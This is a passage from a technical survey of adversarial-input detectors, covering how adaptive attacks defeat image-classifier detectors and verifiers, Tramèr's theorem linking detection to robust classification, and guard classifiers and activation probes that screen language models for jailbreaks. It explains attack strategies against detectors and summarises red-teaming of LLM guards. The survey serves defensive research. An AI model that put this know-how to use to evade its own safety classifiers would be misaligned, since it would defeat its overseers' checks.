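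The attack on the generative version had a similar fault. Its loss was the highest score among the wrong classes. If the dog detector gives 5 and the highest-scoring wrong detector gives 2, a change that adds 3 to every score raises them to 8 and 5. The loss improves by 3, but the system still outputs "dog".

Tramèr and colleagues' attack first fixes a target class t. Against the integrated version, it makes the classifier output t by a small margin and then raises only the score of detector t. Against the generative version, it raises detector t's score above all the others and then raises it further. The attack runs 100 steps of PGD for each of the nine wrong classes and keeps the best result.

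The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of attacked images that the system either labels correctly or rejects. The perturbation budget is 8/255 and the false positive rate is 5%.

| Version | Designers' attack | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

Doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered these figures by only one more point, so Tramèr and colleagues doubt that a better attack would reduce them much further. Unlike the log-odds test's figures, these did not fall to zero, but 37% is a poor result for a defence that uses ten networks. The adversarially trained classifier that Yin and colleagues used for comparison labelled 46.9% of attacked images correctly without rejecting any.

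Some of the remaining weakness may arise because the cat detector is trained to give altered dogs a low score, but the dog detector is not trained to keep giving them a high one. An attacker on the generative version can therefore lower the dog score as well as raise the cat score. Tramèr and colleagues suggest training every detector on attacked versions of every image.

### Retraining on orthogonal PGD

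Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, trained detectors on images made to attack them, a procedure they call RADAR. They made these images with the two methods of Bryniarski and colleagues, which work on one goal at a time. Each detector is a full image network of the same design as the classifier, with one output for ordinary images and one for adversarial images. The classifier never changes. They tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, the SVHN house numbers and 50 classes from ImageNet.

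Lapid and colleagues first trained the detectors on ordinary PGD images. All the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against PGD but, with few exceptions, close to 0.00 against orthogonal PGD, which means they scored the attacked images as less likely to be adversarial than the unmodified ones. The researchers then trained the detectors for another 20 epochs to flag images attacked with orthogonal PGD, generating new attacks for every batch. The table shows how often attacks with a budget of 16/255 fooled both networks at a false positive rate of 5%, averaged over the six designs.

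| Images | Attack | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Orthogonal PGD | 84% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Selective descent | 85% | 2% |
| SVHN | Orthogonal PGD | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN | Selective descent | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet (50 classes) | Orthogonal PGD | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet (50 classes) | Selective descent | 99% | 0% |

No other detector trained on adaptive attacks has come close to these figures, and there is good reason to suspect that the test attacks were weak. Lapid and colleagues found that detection generally improved as the attacker's budget grew. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a competent attacker should never do worse with more. At some budgets below 16/255, orthogonal PGD fooled both networks up to 17% of the time. The same changes were allowed at 16/255, but the attack did not find them.

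One possible cause is the step size, which the paper gives as 0.03, almost half of the 16/255 budget. Yin and colleagues had found that a detector trained on coarse steps did very well until they attacked it with finer ones, and the same could be true here. If the tests at smaller budgets used the same step size, a single step would have covered nearly all of an 8/255 budget.

Lapid and colleagues also report that the attacker's loss fell to zero within a few steps before retraining, but levelled off at a far higher value afterwards. They treat this as a sign of robustness. It could also mean that the detector's gradients no longer point towards successful changes, though a different search might still find them. An attack that starts from many random points, uses small steps or works without gradients would help distinguish these explanations.

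### A verifier for the classifier's label

In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a second network, which they call a verifier, and several simpler scores in the same experiment, attacking each one directly. The verifier is a complete classifier, with one output for each class instead of a single output for "adversarial". In the main experiments, both networks are ResNet-18s, and the verifier starts as a copy of the trained classifier, after which only the verifier changes.

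Each round of training first makes a difficult example. Write f for the classifier, g for the verifier and L for the usual classification loss, which is low when a network gives a label a high probability. For an image x with true label y, the attack picks a wrong label r and looks for an image x̃ within 8/255 of x that minimises

L(f(x̃), r) − L(g(x̃), y) + 0.05 · G(x̃, r)

The first term moves the classifier towards the wrong label. The second has a minus sign, so the attack also pushes the verifier away from the true label. The third term, G, is low when the activations in the classifier's later layers resemble those of a real image of class r. To compute it, Vashagh and Razavi-Far pick up to 256 activations per class that best separate real members of the class from altered images with the same label. They call the typical values of these activations the class's signature.

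The verifier then trains on both the original and the altered image by minimising

L(g(x), y) + 1.5 · L(g(x̃), y) + 0.5 · D( f(x), g(x) )

The first two terms train it to recover the true label with and without the attack. D measures how far its probabilities for the original image are from the classifier's, and keeps the two networks' outputs close on ordinary inputs.

This is very similar to adversarial training. The main differences are that the training attack also has to fool a separate, unprotected classifier, and that the user never sees the verifier's own label. In use, the classifier assigns a label ŷ, and the detector's score is

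A(x) = 1 − p(ŷ | x)

where p(ŷ | x) is the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. The signatures play no part at this stage.

Each class has its own threshold, set so that 5% of ordinary held-out images with that label score above it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier labels an altered picture of a dog as "cat", and that the verifier gives dog a probability of 0.55 and cat 0.30. The score is 0.70. If the verifier often gives real cats a low cat probability, the threshold for cats might be 0.80, and the picture would pass even though the verifier rates dog as more likely. If the classifier had instead labelled the picture "truck", and the threshold for trucks were 0.40, a score of 0.70 would cause the picture to be rejected.

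Rejecting every image on which the two networks disagreed would cause more false alarms than using the class thresholds. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the classifier was 93.4% accurate and the verifier 85.7%, so they must have disagreed on at least 7.7% of images. With the class thresholds, the system rejected 5.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 5.1% of SVHN images and 5.3% of images from STL-10, a collection of larger photographs in ten classes.

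### Attacks on the verifier

The attacker in these tests had full access to both networks. Each test used 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and assigned to a predetermined wrong class after it. The first attack, PGD, ran for 80 steps, compared with seven during training. The second, APGD, is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. The third took images found by AutoAttack and refined them with PGD against the verifier. The fourth was a C&W-style attack limited to an L2 distance of 3.0. The table shows the share of attacks that got past the verifier, averaged over three training runs.

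| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| APGD, 8/255 | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack with refinement, 8/255 | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| C&W, L2 distance up to 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

Against PGD on CIFAR-10, the verifier's TPR falls from 38.8% at an FPR of 5% to 21.5% at 1%. (The class thresholds stopped about 43% of attacks, probably because they differ between classes and rejected slightly more than 5% of ordinary images.)

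The three L∞ attacks gave almost identical results, although the verifier had trained only on PGD. This is limited evidence that the verifier generalizes to other attacks, because all three follow gradients within the same limit and the third ends with the same kind of search as the first.

The predetermined labels also favour the defender. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer can try all nine wrong labels and keep whichever gets past the verifier. When Tramèr and colleagues allowed any wrong label in the attack on Yin and colleagues' detectors and used a better loss, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. The share of attacks that get past the verifier would probably also rise above 57%, though nobody has measured by how much.

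Under the C&W attack, the verifier nearly stops working on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but does better on STL-10 than it did against PGD. Image size could explain much of this difference. On a CIFAR-10 image, the changes the verifier trained on had an L2 length of at most 1.74, so an L2 limit of 3.0 allows all of them and many larger ones. STL-10 photographs are 96 pixels square and have nine times as many values. If the networks read them at full size, the 8/255 limit allows an L2 length of up to 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 is stricter in this sense.

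An L2 distance of 3.0, spread evenly over an image, changes each value by about 14 levels out of 255 in CIFAR-10 and by fewer than 5 in STL-10. The results therefore can't show whether the verifier is weak against L2 attacks specifically or just against larger changes than it trained on. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also describe a direct PGD attack with the same L2 limit, which might have helped answer this, but they report no figures for it.

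The C&W attack on CIFAR-10 also shows that a detector can have an AUC well above chance and still be useless. The AUC was 0.65, but at an FPR of 5% the verifier caught only 2.7% of the attacked images, a smaller share than it rejected among ordinary ones. This would happen if the attack stopped improving an image soon after it passed the verifier. Most attacked images would then score higher than a typical ordinary image but just below the threshold.

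### Maximum probability and energy under direct attack

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four other detectors in the same way, including each detector's score in the loss. Two were the simple logit tests, maximum probability and energy. The other two used the activity of the classifier's inner layers. One measured how far this activity was from what is typical for the predicted class, and the other applied logistic regression to it. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

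| Detector | AUC | TPR at an FPR of 5% | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.791 | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| Maximum probability | 0.027 | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Energy | 0.019 | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| Logistic regression on inner activity | 0.030 | 0.0% | 98.0% |
| Distance from typical inner activity | 0.006 | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The logit tests did no better elsewhere. They let through about 97% of attacks on SVHN and 99.9% on STL-10.

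An AUC of 0.02, where random guessing gives 0.5, means that the test almost always rates an attacked image as more normal than an ordinary one. This happens because fooling the classifier and passing the test hardly conflict. Raising the target's logit makes the classifier choose the target, then increases its confidence in that choice, and also lowers the energy. Even plain targeted PGD, which doesn't take the test into account, pushes both scores in the direction the attacker wants. Against the verifier, the same change must also fool a second network trained to resist it.

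A defender could reverse the rule and flag images that the classifier labels with unusually high confidence. That would catch the attacks in this experiment, but an informed attacker could then stop at ordinary confidence, as the logit-matching attack does.

### Adaptive training or a second network?

In this comparison, only the verifier was trained against adaptive attacks, while the logit tests used a classifier with ordinary training. The gap between 57% and 99% could therefore come from the second network, its training, or both.

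Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that without adaptive training, the second network, a verifier, was as weak a detector as the maximum probability. Removing that training lowered its AUC against PGD on CIFAR-10 from 0.817 to 0.010 and raised the share of attacks that got through from 53.8% to 99.8%.

This version of the experiment puts second networks at a disadvantage because the verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. If it then trains only on ordinary images, it probably stays so similar to the classifier that a change that fools one also fools the other. But the detectors of Lapid and colleagues were separate networks trained to recognise PGD images, and nearly all of them failed just as badly before retraining.

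Tests against unaware attackers don't reveal this weakness. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) trained three small detectors on the inner activity of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and added a linear classifier to confirm each alarm. The system caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 ordinary images. Those attacks targeted only CLIP, not the detection system.

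The other parts of the verifier's training did little to improve detection. Leaving out the signatures raised the average AUC against PGD on CIFAR-10 from 0.791 to 0.832 and reduced the share of attacks that got through from 57.2% to 51.1%, but it lowered the verifier's accuracy on ordinary images. Removing the term that keeps the verifier close to the classifier also lowered accuracy on ordinary images and left the AUC about the same.

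The signatures may do harm for the same reason that Yin and colleagues' attack fell short. A training attack that uses part of its budget to imitate the classifier's internal activity attacks the verifier less strongly. A real attacker has no reason to imitate that activity, because the finished detector doesn't use it.

### Logit tests on an adversarially trained classifier

A fair comparison would apply the logit tests to a classifier that was also trained against attacks. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* reports results for such a classifier, using a test that rejects images whose maximum probability falls below a threshold. The threshold is set to reject 1% of correctly classified ordinary images. The attacks maximise the classifier's confidence in a wrong label, and only the most successful of seven attacks counts for each image. The table gives the share of wrong labels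 among the CIFAR-10 images that can pass the test.

| Training of the classifier | L∞ budget of 0.03 | L2 budget of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 59.9% | 98.3% |
| Adversarial, larger network | 45.1% | 98.7% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 68.4% | 52.2% |

The first row agrees with the results of Vashagh and Razavi-Far. With adversarial training, the same simple test fails about as often as the verifier, and less often with the larger network. Its false positive rate is also lower, at about 1% compared with 5% for the verifier.

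The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the networks differ and a budget of 0.03 is slightly smaller than 8/255. In other ways the conditions were harder for the logit test, since the attacker could choose any wrong label and the count includes images that the classifier would have misclassified without an attack. The verifier's advantage over the maximum probability therefore seems to disappear once both have had adversarial training.

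The L2 column suggests that the verifier's failure under the C&W attack also comes from how it was trained. Classifiers trained only on L∞ attacks failed almost completely against L2 attacks, just as the verifier did. Confidence-calibrated training did much better against L2 attacks, although a later, stronger attack removed most of that advantage.

Pang and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison, because they tested logit scores and trained detectors on adversarially trained classifiers of the same design. Their trained detectors are second heads, small networks that share most of their layers with the classifier. One is SelectiveNet, an earlier design, and the other is their own, which learns to correct the classifier's confidence. The table shows each system's accuracy on the PGD images it accepted. The attack budget was 8/255, and the threshold rejected at most 5% of correctly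 classified images. The energy score here includes extra training alongside the classifier.

| Rejection score | Accuracy on accepted images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 57.3% | 0.768 |
| Energy | 57.0% | 0.763 |
| SelectiveNet head | 56.4% | 0.730 |
| Pang and colleagues' head | 58.2% | 0.776 |

All four are within two points of one another. The maximum probability, which needs no extra parameters, beats one of the two trained heads. However, these attackers ignored the rejection rule.

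Pang and colleagues also included both heads in their search for the smallest change that fools both the classifier and the detector. Measured in L∞, fooling their own head required a change only 3% larger than fooling the energy score did, and fooling the SelectiveNet head required one 19% smaller. In L2, their head required a change 36% larger than the energy score did. So a trained head can add some resistance to an informed attacker, but the amount depends on the head and on how the change is measured. Both heads share the classifier's layers, and a separate network might add more.

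A separate verifier has a practical advantage even if it detects attacks no better, because the developer can leave the original classifier unchanged. In the experiments in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, adversarial training raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 8.3% to 19.4%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier had a similar loss of accuracy, to 85.7%, but its users still receive the labels of a classifier that is right 93% of the time. The drawback is that the system rejects about one in eighteen ordinary images.

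## Whether detecting adversarial inputs can be easier than classifying them correctly

The verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far let through more than half of the attacks aimed at it, although it only had to reject wrong labels, not supply the right ones. Designers of detectors have usually assumed that this is easier. Yin and colleagues argued in *GAT* (2019), a version of their paper on class detectors, that a robust classifier must keep working on adversarial examples, whereas a detector only has to recognise them. Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that this advantage is limited, because a detector that withstands every change up to a distance ε can be used to build a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2. A strong claim about detection therefore implies a strong claim about classification, even though the resulting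 classifier would be far too slow to use.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as a single function f, which gives each input either a label or a rejection. Its robust risk with detection at distance ε is the share of ordinary images x, with true label y, for which

f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) ∉ {y, reject} for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

where d is the distance between two images. The system succeeds on an image only if it accepts the original, labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the budget. The condition on the original disqualifies a detector that rejects everything. One minus this risk is the robust accuracy with detection.

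Given a possibly altered input x̂, the new classifier runs f and returns its label if f accepts x̂. If f rejects x̂, the new classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and returns f's label for that input. If it finds none, it picks a label at random.

To see why this works, suppose that f is robust at ε on an image x with true label y, and that an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. If f accepts x̂, its label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If f rejects x̂ and the search finds an accepted input x′, the triangle inequality gives

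d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the label of x′ must be y as well. In the third case, f rejects everything within ε/2 of x̂. This cannot happen, because x itself is in that region and f accepts it. The new classifier therefore makes no more errors under attack at ε/2 than the detector makes at ε. It is also at least as accurate as f on ordinary images, since it keeps every label that f gives them.

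An example shows why the distance has to be halved. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a dog in one direction, and f labels it "dog" for changes of size up to 1, rejects it for changes from 1 to 8, and labels it "cat" beyond 8. Then f is robust at a distance of 8, and the search covers a distance of 4 on either side of the input. If the attacker moves the picture by 4, the search covers changes from 0 to 8, where the only label is "dog". If the attacker moves it by 6, the search covers changes from 2 to 10 and finds only "cat".

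The search makes the classifier slow. The region of inputs that a neural network accepts has no simple shape, so no known fast method is guaranteed to find an accepted input whenever one exists.

Tramèr points out that the same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. If a sender encodes each bit by repeating it three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. An ordinary image corresponds to a valid message and an altered image to a corrupted one.

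### From a classifier to a detector

The theorem's converse also holds, so a defender can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector classifies the input, searches within ε/2 of it for an input that gets a different label, and rejects the original input if it finds one.

Suppose the classifier mislabels an altered image x̂ within ε of x, and the detector accepts x̂. Then the classifier gives every input within ε/2 of x̂ the same wrong label, including the point halfway between x and x̂. That point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust on x.

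This construction lowers accuracy on ordinary images, because the detector rejects any unaltered image that has a class boundary within ε/2. The detector's accuracy on ordinary images equals the classifier's accuracy under attacks of size ε/2. For example, a classifier that labels 94% of ordinary images correctly, but only 75% under attacks of 8/255, would yield a detector for attacks of 16/255 that accepts and correctly labels only 75% of ordinary images.

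Some certified classifiers come close to making this construction practical. For many inputs, they provide a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the label, which makes the search unnecessary. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector built by another group reached 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%. The theorem did not require the results to be this close, since extra computing time can produce better certificates. But they suggest that allowing rejection made similar accuracy possible at about twice the budget, and little more.

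### A test of plausibility

Tramèr uses the theorem to judge claims about detectors. He compares two hypothetical results on CIFAR-10, a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 and a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. Researchers would have doubted the classifier immediately, because the best known result at 4/255 without extra training data was about 79%. They might have been less suspicious of the detector, although the theorem shows that if such a detector exists, so does such a classifier.

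Classifiers have improved since then, and the record accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of 8/255 is now about 74% to 75%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests them with AutoAttack. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 labelled 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.3% under attacks of 8/255. The 98 classifiers tested at 8/255 averaged 53.4% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives first place to a different classifier, which reached 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

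The ranking has no CIFAR-10 results at 4/255. Accuracy cannot rise as the attacker's budget grows, so Bunzel's best classifier must score between 75.3% and 93.6% at 4/255. If its accuracy falls evenly with the budget, it would score about 84%. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the classifier in Tramèr's comparison lost accuracy slowly at first, with 85% at 2/255, 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would probably still imply a classifier with record accuracy at 4/255, but it would beat the previous best by around five points instead of eleven.

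### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Most of the papers gave separate error rates instead of a robust accuracy, so he used a lower bound that amounts to

robust accuracy with detection ≥ TPR − FPR − classifier's error rate

One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, caught 81% of adversarial inputs under an adaptive attack with an L2 budget of 4.0 and wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary images. Its classifier mislabelled 5% of ordinary images. By the theorem, these results imply a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.0, but the best real classifier had 10%. The same detector's results on MNIST were even less plausible, because the budget was much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have substituted a real image of another digit.

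Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. Tramèr describes the implied robustness as far beyond the state of the art, though for three of them the margin was only two to seven points. Few of the 14 were strictly second networks or logit tests, and many applied statistical tests to the activity of the classifier's inner layers. The table shows the four that best represent the two kinds.

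| Detector | Kind | Images and budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier in Tramèr's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | Trained network | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| One detector per class (Yin and colleagues) | Second networks | CIFAR-10, L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Unusual class probabilities | Close to a logit test | CIFAR-10, L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
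| Log-odds test (Roth and colleagues) | Logit test | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

The third row shows the detector based on class profiles, which Tramèr and colleagues had already evaded. It belongs to a generative classifier, which computes the logit for each class from how well it can reconstruct the input as a member of that class.

The log-odds test was one of only two detectors whose claims did not exceed the record, because its designers tested it against an informed attacker. Those figures give a result near 66%, while their figures for an unaware attacker would have given about 95% and exceeded it. A better attack later reduced the test's detection rate to zero, so a claim below the record can still be wrong.

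Some of the old claims look less extraordinary beside today's records, but at least five of the twelve still exceed them. Two imply about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 10/255 and 13/255, while the record is 75.3% at the easier budget of 8/255. Yin and colleagues' figure implies 90% at an L2 distance of 0.85, but the best classifier in Bunzel's study reached 87.3% at 0.5. The claim for another detector implies 96% at 2/255, which no CIFAR-10 classifier in the study reaches even on ordinary images. On ImageNet, the claim for an early test by Hendrycks and Gimpel (not their maximum-probability baseline) implies 76% at 5/255, while the record at 4/255 is 62.1%.

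The check can be applied to newer detectors too. Lapid and colleagues reported that attacks of 16/255 on CIFAR-10 succeeded at most 2% of the time at a false positive rate of 5%. Even if their classifiers mislabelled a tenth of ordinary images, this would imply a classifier with about 83% robust accuracy at 8/255, well above the record. That adds to the evidence that their attacks were too weak. The verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far easily passes. Its error rates give a robust accuracy with detection of about 30% at 8/255, which is modest beside the 75% of images that the best classifier labels correctly at the same budget without rejecting any. (That classifier is also a much larger network.)

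### Does computing time matter?

The theorem does not rule out the detectors' claimed robustness, because the classifier it produces has no limit on its running time, and slow classifiers may be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether they are, but argues that robustness is limited by a lack of data rather than computing. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, yet the resulting classifiers do much worse on new ones. His construction adds no training data to a finished detector and only uses extra computing time when it classifies an input.

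Later work makes the distinction between data and computing less clear, because Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy by training on 300 million synthetic images, which were themselves produced by computing. They predict that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90% however much computing developers use. In a small study, they estimated that people would also score about 90%, since roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. They estimate that matching people would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best classifier. If these estimates are right, any detector with more than 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply a classifier better than people at 8/255.

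There is also a theoretical reason to think that a defender might gain an advantage by spending time on each input. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that attacking a neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Finding parameters that make a network robust on even one input is believed to be harder still. But if the defence attacks each incoming input itself to see whether the label is stable, the attacker has the harder problem. Running this defence is NP-hard, while evading it is in the same harder class as finding robust parameters. These proofs concern the worst case, so they do not establish how large the advantage would be in practice.

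### Weaker attackers and other kinds of change

The theorem requires a detector that withstands every change within the budget, so a detector that catches 99% of PGD images may imply nothing about classification. If it accepts some mislabelled images that PGD never produces, the search in Tramèr's construction may find one and return the wrong label. His check therefore shows that the published detection rates were poor estimates of what an informed attacker could do, though they may have been accurate for the attacks used.

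The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that this requirement excludes attacks that cover part of an image with a printed patch, if the size of the attack is measured by the size of the patch.

The theorem applies equally to a second network with millions of parameters and to a threshold on one logit, because it depends only on the labels and rejections the system outputs.

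### The case for rejecting inputs

Defenders of detection can reply that a factor of two in the budget is useful. By the estimate above, the best classifier is about ten points more accurate at 4/255 than at 8/255, and a detector could in principle gain those ten points at 8/255. Tramèr accepts that trying to match his slow constructions at a practical speed could be useful research.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* describes such an attempt. The system takes an adversarially trained classifier, runs ten steps of PGD on each input to look for a different label within a small radius r, and rejects the input if it finds one. By the midpoint argument, if this search were exact, the classifier would have to be robust at the larger of r and ε − r for the system to be robust at ε. This requirement is weakest at r = ε/2, the radius in Tramèr's converse, but the system then rejects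 many ordinary images. The experiments, with ε = 8/255, used an r of about 1.4/255, which kept false alarms on correctly classified images to about 5% but would require the classifier to be robust at 6.6/255 instead of 4/255.

This check, which searches around the input, had a robust accuracy with detection of 57.1% on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attacks of size 8/255. A threshold on the same classifier's maximum probability, set to the same false-alarm rate, had 50.0%.

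The other main argument for rejection is that a refusal can be much safer than a wrong answer, for instance in a self-driving car. But if the car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over. Tramèr's measure doesn't penalize rejecting an altered image, however small the change, so a system can score well even if attackers can shut it down by triggering rejections. On MNIST, confidence-calibrated training had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% and rejected only 1.8% of ordinary digits. Yet for 99.3% of the test digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.02 could cause a rejection.

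*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* counts rejecting an input with only a small change as an error. When this penalty covered changes up to a twentieth of the 8/255 budget, the score of confidence-calibrated training on CIFAR-10 fell from 27.7% to zero, while the consistency check's score stayed at 57.1%.

All these results concern classification, where each input has one right label. When many answers are acceptable, detection can be the harder task. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, proved that detecting attacks and answering correctly despite them are equivalent for classification in their framework. They also constructed a generative task in which a defender can answer correctly but cannot detect the attacks, if certain cryptographic tools are secure. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does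 More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved under similar assumptions that, on some generative tasks, a defender who computes further after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model. Both papers use tasks designed for the proofs, so it is unknown whether the same gaps exist for the text that language models handle.

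## The same choice for language models: guard classifiers and token-probability tests

A language model such as Claude or Llama writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities. A defender can therefore choose between the same two kinds of detector as for images: a second network that reads the text, or a test on the probabilities the model already computes. The attack is different from the one on images, though. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a chemical weapon, and an attacker looks for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway.

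### A forbidden answer instead of a wrong label

A jailbreak has no perturbation budget, so the attacker can write any text of any length, even if it doesn't resemble an ordinary prompt. Success is also harder to define, because a question can have many harmful answers, some more useful to an attacker than others.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of guards for language models, counts an attack as successful only if the guard allows the prompt or the answer and a judge rates the answer as harmful. The judge is usually another language model. A guard can therefore miss an attack without any harm if the model itself refuses. This gives two rates to report: the share of attacks that the guard lets through and the smaller share that end in a harmful answer.

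Developers may also care less about a single miss. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a subject. They argue that a novice trying to build a weapon would need detailed and correct answers at nearly every step. In their illustrative model, an attacker with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten steps has a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. This assumes the steps are independent, which understates the attacker's chances, since a prompt that works on one question is likely to work on similar ones.

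### Training guard classifiers from written rules

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built a system that adds two guard classifiers, both language models. One reads the user's prompt and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. Training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

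A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers for each category. The developers create more examples by translating and rephrasing these and by applying known jailbreak techniques. They also have a model generate new attacks, and they add a large amount of harmless text to limit false alarms.

The answer classifier has to decide before the answer is complete, because users see the text as it appears. After each token, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. Its training minimises

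λ · L_text + Σₖ L( y, p(harmful | first k tokens) )

where y records whether the complete answer is harmful, L penalises a wrong estimate, and L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, with weight λ. Later in training, the highest estimate so far gradually replaces the current one. This matches how the system works in use, where one high estimate is enough to end the answer.

The main automated test used jailbreak attempts built with techniques left out of training. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of these attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A larger model prompted to act as the classifier, without training for the task, did worse on all three measures.

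These figures are for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. Classifiers built the same way, but with a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 1.74% of traffic. An earlier prototype, which paid volunteers spent thousands of hours attacking, refused about 44%. None of the attacks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, although Anthropic's later summary mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty. No service could run with the prototype's refusal rate, and its resistance is weak evidence of how well the classifiers that refuse less traffic would resist attack.

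### A probe that screens for the guard

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's next system. It replaces the two classifiers with one "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, because the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. That classifier was more robust but cost 50% more to run. To save most of that cost, the system first screens every exchange with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's own inner activity:

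p(harmful) = σ( w · a + b )

Here a is the vector of activations from all the model's layers at the current token, w and b are learned, and σ is the sigmoid function. By the paper's estimate, such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

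The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so the harmless opening of a harmful answer is also labelled "harmful". To avoid teaching the probe that such openings are suspicious, the training averages its logits over 16 tokens and weights each position t in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged logit. If three positions have averaged logits of −4, −3 and 2, the third gets 99% of the weight, and the probe can rate the first two as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a single confident false alarm.

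On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack exercises, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as a guard classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless science questions. The two made fairly different mistakes, so averaging their logits worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the guard classifier, and the system uses a weighted sum of the two logits to decide whether to refuse. It refused 0.05% of all traffic, so it let through about 99% of the exchanges that the probe had sent to the guard classifier.

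The table compares four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Added compute (older design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
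| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

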